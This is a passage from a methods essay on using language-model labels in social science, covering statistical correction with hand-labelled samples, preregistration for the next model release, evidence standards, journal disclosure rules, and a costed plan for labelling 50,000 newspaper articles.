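With 100 hand labels, correcting the estimate lowers the chance of finding the gap by 63 percentage points. But the uncorrected labels work well here only because the labeller's error rates are the same in both newspapers. In the earlier example, where the rates differed and there was no real gap, the uncorrected labels would give a significant result about 91% of the time.

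In this example, the correction also does better than the hand labels alone, as both Gligorić and colleagues and Ludwig and colleagues found with real data. But in tests by Baumann and colleagues, 1,000 hand labels alone gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any remedy that used a model.

Rare categories may explain part of the disagreement. Baumann and colleagues split tasks with up to 48 labels into separate yes-or-no comparisons, and a model's labels for a rare category can add more noise than information. Both correction methods are designed to limit this, but they worked poorly with small samples, and Baumann and colleagues sometimes had to change the settings to get a result. The studies also used different measures: Ludwig and colleagues and Gligorić and colleagues measured how precise the estimates were, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether a significance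 test gave the same result as it did with the full set of human labels.

The method of choosing texts for hand-labelling made little difference. Using the hand labels to pick the best model lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

Baumann and colleagues suggest mixing human and model labels without correction when missing a real effect would be worse than reporting a false one, as in a replication study. This advice is hard to accept, because a successful replication is weak evidence if the method finds an effect in about a third of cases where there is none.

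### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Statistical correction also doesn't stop a researcher from trying many prompts and reporting the most favourable result. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which the researcher publishes the analysis plan before collecting data. It works poorly with language models, because a researcher can privately test many prompts on an existing model and then register the one that gave the result they wanted.

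Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this:

1. The researcher settles the prompt, settings and analysis using current models.
2. The researcher registers the plan, with a rule that says which future models qualify.
3. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it.

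Nobody can tune a prompt to a model that hasn't been released. Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher willing to use a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI would have waited a median of only about ten days for a new release.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect, so they didn't have to treat human labels as the truth. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. The researchers used 11 configurations of prompts and settings, some of which encouraged a false result. They counted a configuration as successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

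Across 20 models, the false result disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure, registering the experiment in March 2026. Seven configurations had given a false result on GPT-5.4, the last model released before registration. Six of them did not give one on Grok 4.20, the first model released after registration. The seven configurations cover only two tasks and are not separate research findings, and the 95% confidence interval for the six-in-seven success rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

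The diary results are weaker than they look. Thomas and colleagues counted a result if the model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model choosing at random would do that in about 31% of tests, and only 24% of all the diary results did. Statistical significance would require 59, which only 2 of the 184 usable results reached. The researchers acknowledge this and say they chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts. If results were independent from one model to the next, about 76% of the false results would have disappeared, close to the 73% that did. Most of the false results were probably chance fluctuations, which might also have disappeared on a new set of diaries.

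The reviews are a better test, because labelling any of them as AI-written is an error. Only about 12% of the results from the reviews met the threshold, but 6 of the 23 false results appeared again on the next model. For example, giving the model ten reviews at a time, as an honest researcher might well do to save money, produced false results on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were released one after another. The five newest models in the study never labelled more than about 2% of the reviews as AI-written.

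The procedure didn't seem to hide real effects. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, and the next model detected the difference about as often as a second run of the same model did. Even when the configuration with the strongest false result was chosen, at least 60% of such results still disappeared.

Preregistration for the next model can't remove an error that old and new models share, such as counting strikes as protests.

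## What evidence should accompany model-generated labels?

The evidence a researcher needs depends on how the labels will be used. A model that labels strikes as protests does little harm if the researcher only wants to find articles worth reading, but it can create a false difference when the researcher compares two newspapers' coverage of protests. Every use calls for a log of the prompt, model version, settings, dates and raw output. Keeping the log takes little effort, and nobody can reconstruct it after the provider withdraws the model.

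| Use | Needed | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a corpus | Label counts, and a reading of some texts under each label | Hand-labelled sample, repeated runs |
| Training another model | Human-labelled test set kept out of training, scores for each category, several training runs | Controlled ablation |
| Estimating how common something is | Random hand-labelled sample, corrected estimate with its interval | Controlled ablation, a second model |
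| Testing a hypothesis | The same, with enough hand labels in each group and an analysis plan fixed beforehand | Controlled ablation, a second model |
| Deciding about a person | A human decision based on that person's text, and tests of whether irrelevant details change the label | Corrected averages |

### Counts, comparisons and decisions

Someone exploring a corpus will read the articles before claiming anything about them, and will notice most false alarms. Missed articles are harder to notice, so the reader should also check some texts labelled OTHER.

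For descriptive work, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends checking that labels are stable, but not necessarily validating them against human labels. This is too lenient for published counts, because a labeller can overcount protests by the same amount on every run. A published rate needs to be corrected for labelling errors, whether it is the share of articles about protests or the share of an AI system's answers that a model judge calls harmful.

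Controlled ablation is optional for such estimates because the correction removes the average error whatever its cause. It is necessary if the researcher will label next year's articles without a new hand-labelled sample, if the coders may make the same mistake as the labeller, or if the error is too rare to show up in a random sample.

Correcting estimates with hand labels is most important for hypothesis tests. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared the incivility of tweets by Republican and Democratic legislators. The coefficient for Republicans was negative with human labels but positive with all ten combinations of language model and prompt, and eight of the positive coefficients were statistically significant. Correcting the estimates with hand labels for 10% of the tweets brought them within about 0.02 of the coefficient from human labels.

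However, the correction reduced precision. The 95% interval was 0.25 wide with the hand labels alone, 0.30 with the best model's labels added and 0.46 with the worst model's. Combining three open models only matched the precision of the hand labels alone. Versions of the correction that choose the weight λ from the data should avoid most of this loss, but researchers should still report the uncorrected, hand-label-only and corrected estimates side by side, and say in advance which one they will rely on.

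Correcting for label errors doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so it isn't enough when labels inform decisions about a person. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* advises against using model labels for hiring, performance evaluation or clinical diagnosis, except as advice under strict human oversight. The person deciding should read the text before seeing the label, since reviewers who see a suggestion first tend to accept it. It is also essential to test whether irrelevant details change the labels. For example, a famous name raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's leadership ratings of job applicants, which an average error rate would not have revealed.

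### Labels as training data

Researchers often use a large model to label a few thousand texts and then train a small classifier on those labels. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained a RoBERTa classifier on human labels and on labels from two small Qwen2.5 models. They trained each version five times. The table compares human labels with those from the larger Qwen model (7 billion parameters).

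| Dataset | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, model labels | Same prediction in all five runs, human labels | Same prediction in all five runs, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.0% | 90% | 87% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 92.7% | 95% | 69% |
| Party manifestos | 83.6% | 71.5% | 82% | 30% |
| Toxic tweets | 91.1% | 83.9% | 89% | 77% |

On product categories, accuracy fell by less than 4 points, but the share of texts with the same prediction in every run fell by 26 points. A researcher who trained the classifier once would see only the small drop in accuracy. Performance on rare categories also fell by more than overall accuracy did. On the toxic tweets, macro F1 fell from 75 to 57.

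Performance also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\right].$$

Here *P* is the true probability of each label for a text, *P*ₛ is the labeller's version, *P̂* is the classifier's, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. More training texts shrink the second part by bringing the classifier closer to the labeller, but they can't reduce the first part, which is the labeller's systematic error.

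Lu and Smith found that replacing the labels the model was least sure of with human ones helped little. It worked better to have the model label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and to use human labels wherever its answers differed. They conclude that neither remedy stabilised training, but in their results the second nearly did on every dataset except the toxic tweets. On the manifestos, 82% of predictions were again the same in all five runs. How much this method reduces human labelling depends on how many texts people have to relabel.

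Both labellers were small models. A leading model from 2026 would make fewer mistakes, but those would still pass to the classifier. The test set must therefore have human labels, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* stresses keeping the test set out of both the prompt's examples and the training data.

### Two published protocols

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* turns the sources of unstable labels into a checklist.

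| Source of variance | Some of the suggested diagnostics |
|---|---|
| Vague definition | Expert review of the definition, comparison with a small human sample |
| Prompt and context | Reordering options, paraphrasing the prompt, removing names |
| Model preferences | Changing the role given to the model, comparing model families |
| Extracting the label | Counting invalid answers, testing the parser on awkward cases |
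| System and aggregation | Rerunning a fixed set of texts after any version change, comparing ways to combine labels |

The protocol's advice is sound, but its headline figures are easy to misread. It reports shifts of 12 to 85 percentage points from "minor design choices". Most of the demonstrations use a single pair of business descriptions, which a model labelled 20 times in each condition, so they can't show how much a change would matter across a corpus. The 85-point shift came from telling the model to judge as an environmental activist instead of as the company's founder, which arguably changes the question.

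For a task with one label per text, the protocol recommends at least three prompt wordings with ten runs each, and preferably three to five wordings with 20 runs each on two models. This takes 30 to 200 calls per text, or 1.5 to 10 million for 50,000 texts. The protocol permits a single final run once the researcher has fixed the rules for combining labels, so doing the repeated runs on a sample is a sensible compromise. It also suggests hand-labelling 5 to 10% of the corpus, but a percentage is a poor rule because precision depends mostly on the number of hand labels, and 5% could mean 50 texts in a corpus of 1,000 or 50,000 in a corpus of a million.

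Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, worry that the provider will retire the model before anyone can repeat the study. They argue that comparing a replacement with the original makes sense only after the researcher has controlled four sources of error: the guidelines, the human baseline, the prompt and the model.

Their account of the human baseline shows why agreement can mislead. Let *T* be the share of labels that are right and *R* the share that match the coders. If the coders are wrong at rate *e* and choose evenly among the wrong options of *K* labels, then

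$$R = aT + b + J, \qquad a = 1 - e - \frac{e}{K-1}, \qquad b = \frac{e}{K-1}.$$

*J* is the extra agreement that arises when the model and the coders tend to give the same answers, including the same mistakes. With two labels and coders who are wrong 10% of the time, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.1. A model that is right 95% of the time and makes independent mistakes matches the coders on 86% of texts. A model that is right 90% of the time but makes exactly the same mistakes as the coders matches them on 100%, so a researcher who chose the model with the higher agreement would pick the less accurate one.

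Cheng and colleagues recommend coders who helped to develop the guidelines. When labelling the intent of customer-service messages, three such coders had an average kappa of 0.61, while three who had only the written guidelines reached 0.23. This difference is a good reason to use trained coders, but it also suggests that the written guidelines, which are all the model has, left out rules the trained coders knew.

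Revising the guidelines over several rounds raised the model's kappa by 0.1 to 0.5. The true gain is probably smaller, because the reference labels came from people using the revised guidelines. In a simulation with better coders and more accurate models, 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 89.6% of the time, up from 31.7%. That is still below 95%, so estimates based on better labels still need a statistical correction.

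Cheng and colleagues compare the chosen model with open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep, in case the chosen model is retired. On every task where a closed model did best, they found at least one open model whose accuracy was not significantly different. This is a weak test with the 100 to 200 texts they recommend. Suppose the open model is 5 points less accurate, and exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of texts. A sample of 200 would detect the difference only about a third of the time. It would be better to decide how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable and require a confidence interval that rules out a larger one. Saving the original labels lets others repeat the published analysis without the model, so a backup model matters mainly for labelling new texts.

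### What journals and professional bodies require

Published practice falls well short of either protocol. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined all 27 papers that used a language model to measure a social concept and appeared in eight leading journals from 2023 to 2025. The papers contained 50 measurement tasks. In 29 tasks the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, and only four prompts had a detailed definition. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks. One paper checked 50 posts out of 68,000. Agreement of 90% on 50 texts has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the small number of posts checked matters more than the small share.

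Missing answers were another weak point. One paper discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another asked the model again until it returned a number. If the filter blocks more texts from one group than another, discarding them biases the comparison. Desai and colleagues call on journals to write explicit reporting rules for such measurements.

The American Journal of Political Science (AJPS) updated its AI policy in August 2026. Authors must name each tool, the task and the degree of human oversight, and give the version and dates when available. The journal can decline a paper that does not disclose this information. But the policy does not require the prompt, a hand-labelled sample, error rates or a corrected estimate. An author could comply by writing that Claude labelled 50,000 articles in October and that an assistant reviewed the output, although authors remain responsible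 for accuracy. The journal described political scientists as sharply divided over AI when it announced the change, and it left the policy open to revision (AJPS 2026).

Survey researchers have more detailed rules. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research to disclose whether people, software or AI did the coding. They must name the platform used for any automated coding and give its parameters or decision rules. They must also report any estimates of agreement between human coders. The code requires members to take all reasonable steps to ensure validity, but leaves recommendations on best practice to separate documents.

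*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), from an AAPOR task force, treats validation and human oversight as required disclosures and warns against relying only on language models to evaluate other models' work. It sets no universal pass marks, which is reasonable given how much tasks differ. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) reports that recent software engineering guidelines also call for prompts, interaction logs, validation procedures and limitations.

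Most of these rules cover what researchers did, not how well it worked. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want authors to publish the full final prompt, the number of runs, and a summary of the prompts they tried, but concede that this doesn't prevent prompt-hacking. A journal could provide much of the missing evidence by also requiring authors to report the number of hand labels and how they chose them, the error rates in each group they compare, and the corrected estimate.

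### A plan for 50,000 articles

Suppose a researcher has 25,000 articles from each of two newspapers and wants to know which paper covers protests more often. Under the Port Ellery codebook, a strike counts as a protest only if a demonstration accompanies it.

1. **Fix the labeller.** Two people label 300 pilot articles, revise the codebook and try five prompts. The researcher then fixes the codebook, prompt and dated model version, and registers the analysis. (Registering it for the next model to be released would give more protection against prompt-hacking.) The labeller may answer "cannot determine", and must quote the words that justify any other label.
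2. **Test evidence removal.** The researcher deletes the event from 300 other articles, and an equally long irrelevant passage from a control version of each. Someone who hasn't seen the originals checks the edits. The labeller passes if it gives an unsupported label to at most 8 of the 300, which puts its failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence. A labeller that truly fails 2% of the time would pass about 85% of the time.
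3. **Test the strike rule.** Another 300 articles describe a strike without a demonstration, and a second version of each adds a march. The answer should change from OTHER to PROTEST. The pass mark is again at most 8 failed pairs.
4. **Test stability.** The labeller labels 1,000 articles four times, and once more with the definitions in reverse order. It passes if reversing the order changes at most 5 percentage points more labels than an ordinary rerun does, using the upper end of the 95% interval.
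5. **Label the corpus once.** Repeated runs are unnecessary here, because the hand-labelled sample will also measure random errors.
6. **Label a random sample by hand.** Two coders separately label 1,000 articles from each newspaper without seeing the model's answers. An expert settles their disagreements (about 200, if they disagree on 10%) and reviews 100 labels on which they agreed. If all 100 are right, up to about 3% of the agreed labels could still be wrong.
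7. **Correct and report.** The report includes all three estimates and every test result, failures included. It also gives the numbers of abstentions, refusals and invalid answers for each newspaper.

If the labeller fails a test, the researcher can revise the prompt and test it on fresh articles, but must report both attempts. The pass mark should also depend on how much harm errors could do. If 2% of the corpus is silent, a 5% failure rate means about 50 invented labels. Even if all 50 were PROTEST labels in one newspaper, they would shift its PROTEST rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

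A cautious plan can start from the earlier newspaper example, in which protests are equally common in both papers but the labeller's false-positive rate is 5% in one and 15% in the other.

| Labels used | Average estimated gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller only | 7 points | ± 0.8 |
| 2,000 hand labels only | 0 | ± 4.0 |
| Labeller, corrected with 2,000 hand labels | 0 | ± 2.8 |

With the correction, the study would detect a real gap of 4 points about four times in five.

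The costs below assume two minutes per article for each coder, three minutes for the expert, $30 an hour and one cent per model call. Bermejo and colleagues paid roughly 0.05 to 2 cents per article for labelling news articles.

| Step | Hours | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook and pilot | 40 | 1,500 |
| Evidence-removal and strike tests | 40 | 1,200 |
| Repeated runs and reversed order | 0 | 5,000 |
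| Labelling the corpus | 0 | 50,000 |
| Coders and expert | 148 | 0 |
| Open-weight backup on the hand-labelled sample | 0 | 2,000 |
| Reading errors and writing them up | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **248** | **59,700** |

The total is about $7,400 for labour and $600 for model calls.

### Do the checks cancel the savings?

The full plan costs about $8,000, nearly five times the roughly $1,700 a researcher would spend on only the codebook, the pilot and the main run. In this example, though, the cheaper version would produce a false gap of 7 points with a margin of error of 0.8. Having two coders label all 50,000 articles would take more than 3,300 hours and cost about $100,000.

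That comparison makes the plan look better than it is, because estimating a rate rarely requires hand-labelling a whole corpus. Hand-labelling a random sample of about 4,000 articles, without a model, would also give a margin of 2.8 points, and would cost about $10,000 with the same coders and expert review. The objection is therefore largely right for this one question, since a mediocre labeller saves only about a fifth of the cost.

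A better labeller would change the result. If it found 95% of protests and wrongly flagged 3% of other articles in both papers, the same $8,000 would give a margin of 1.8 points. Matching that by hand would take nearly 10,000 articles and about $23,000. The controlled tests cost only about $1,300 of the $8,000. The hand-labelled sample costs about $4,400, and any sound estimate would need one with or without a model.

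The researcher can use the 300 pilot articles to estimate a rough error rate before spending most of this money. If the labeller is wrong on more than about 20% of them, the simple correction will improve precision little or not at all for a category that covers 30% of the corpus, and the researcher should hand-label a larger sample instead.
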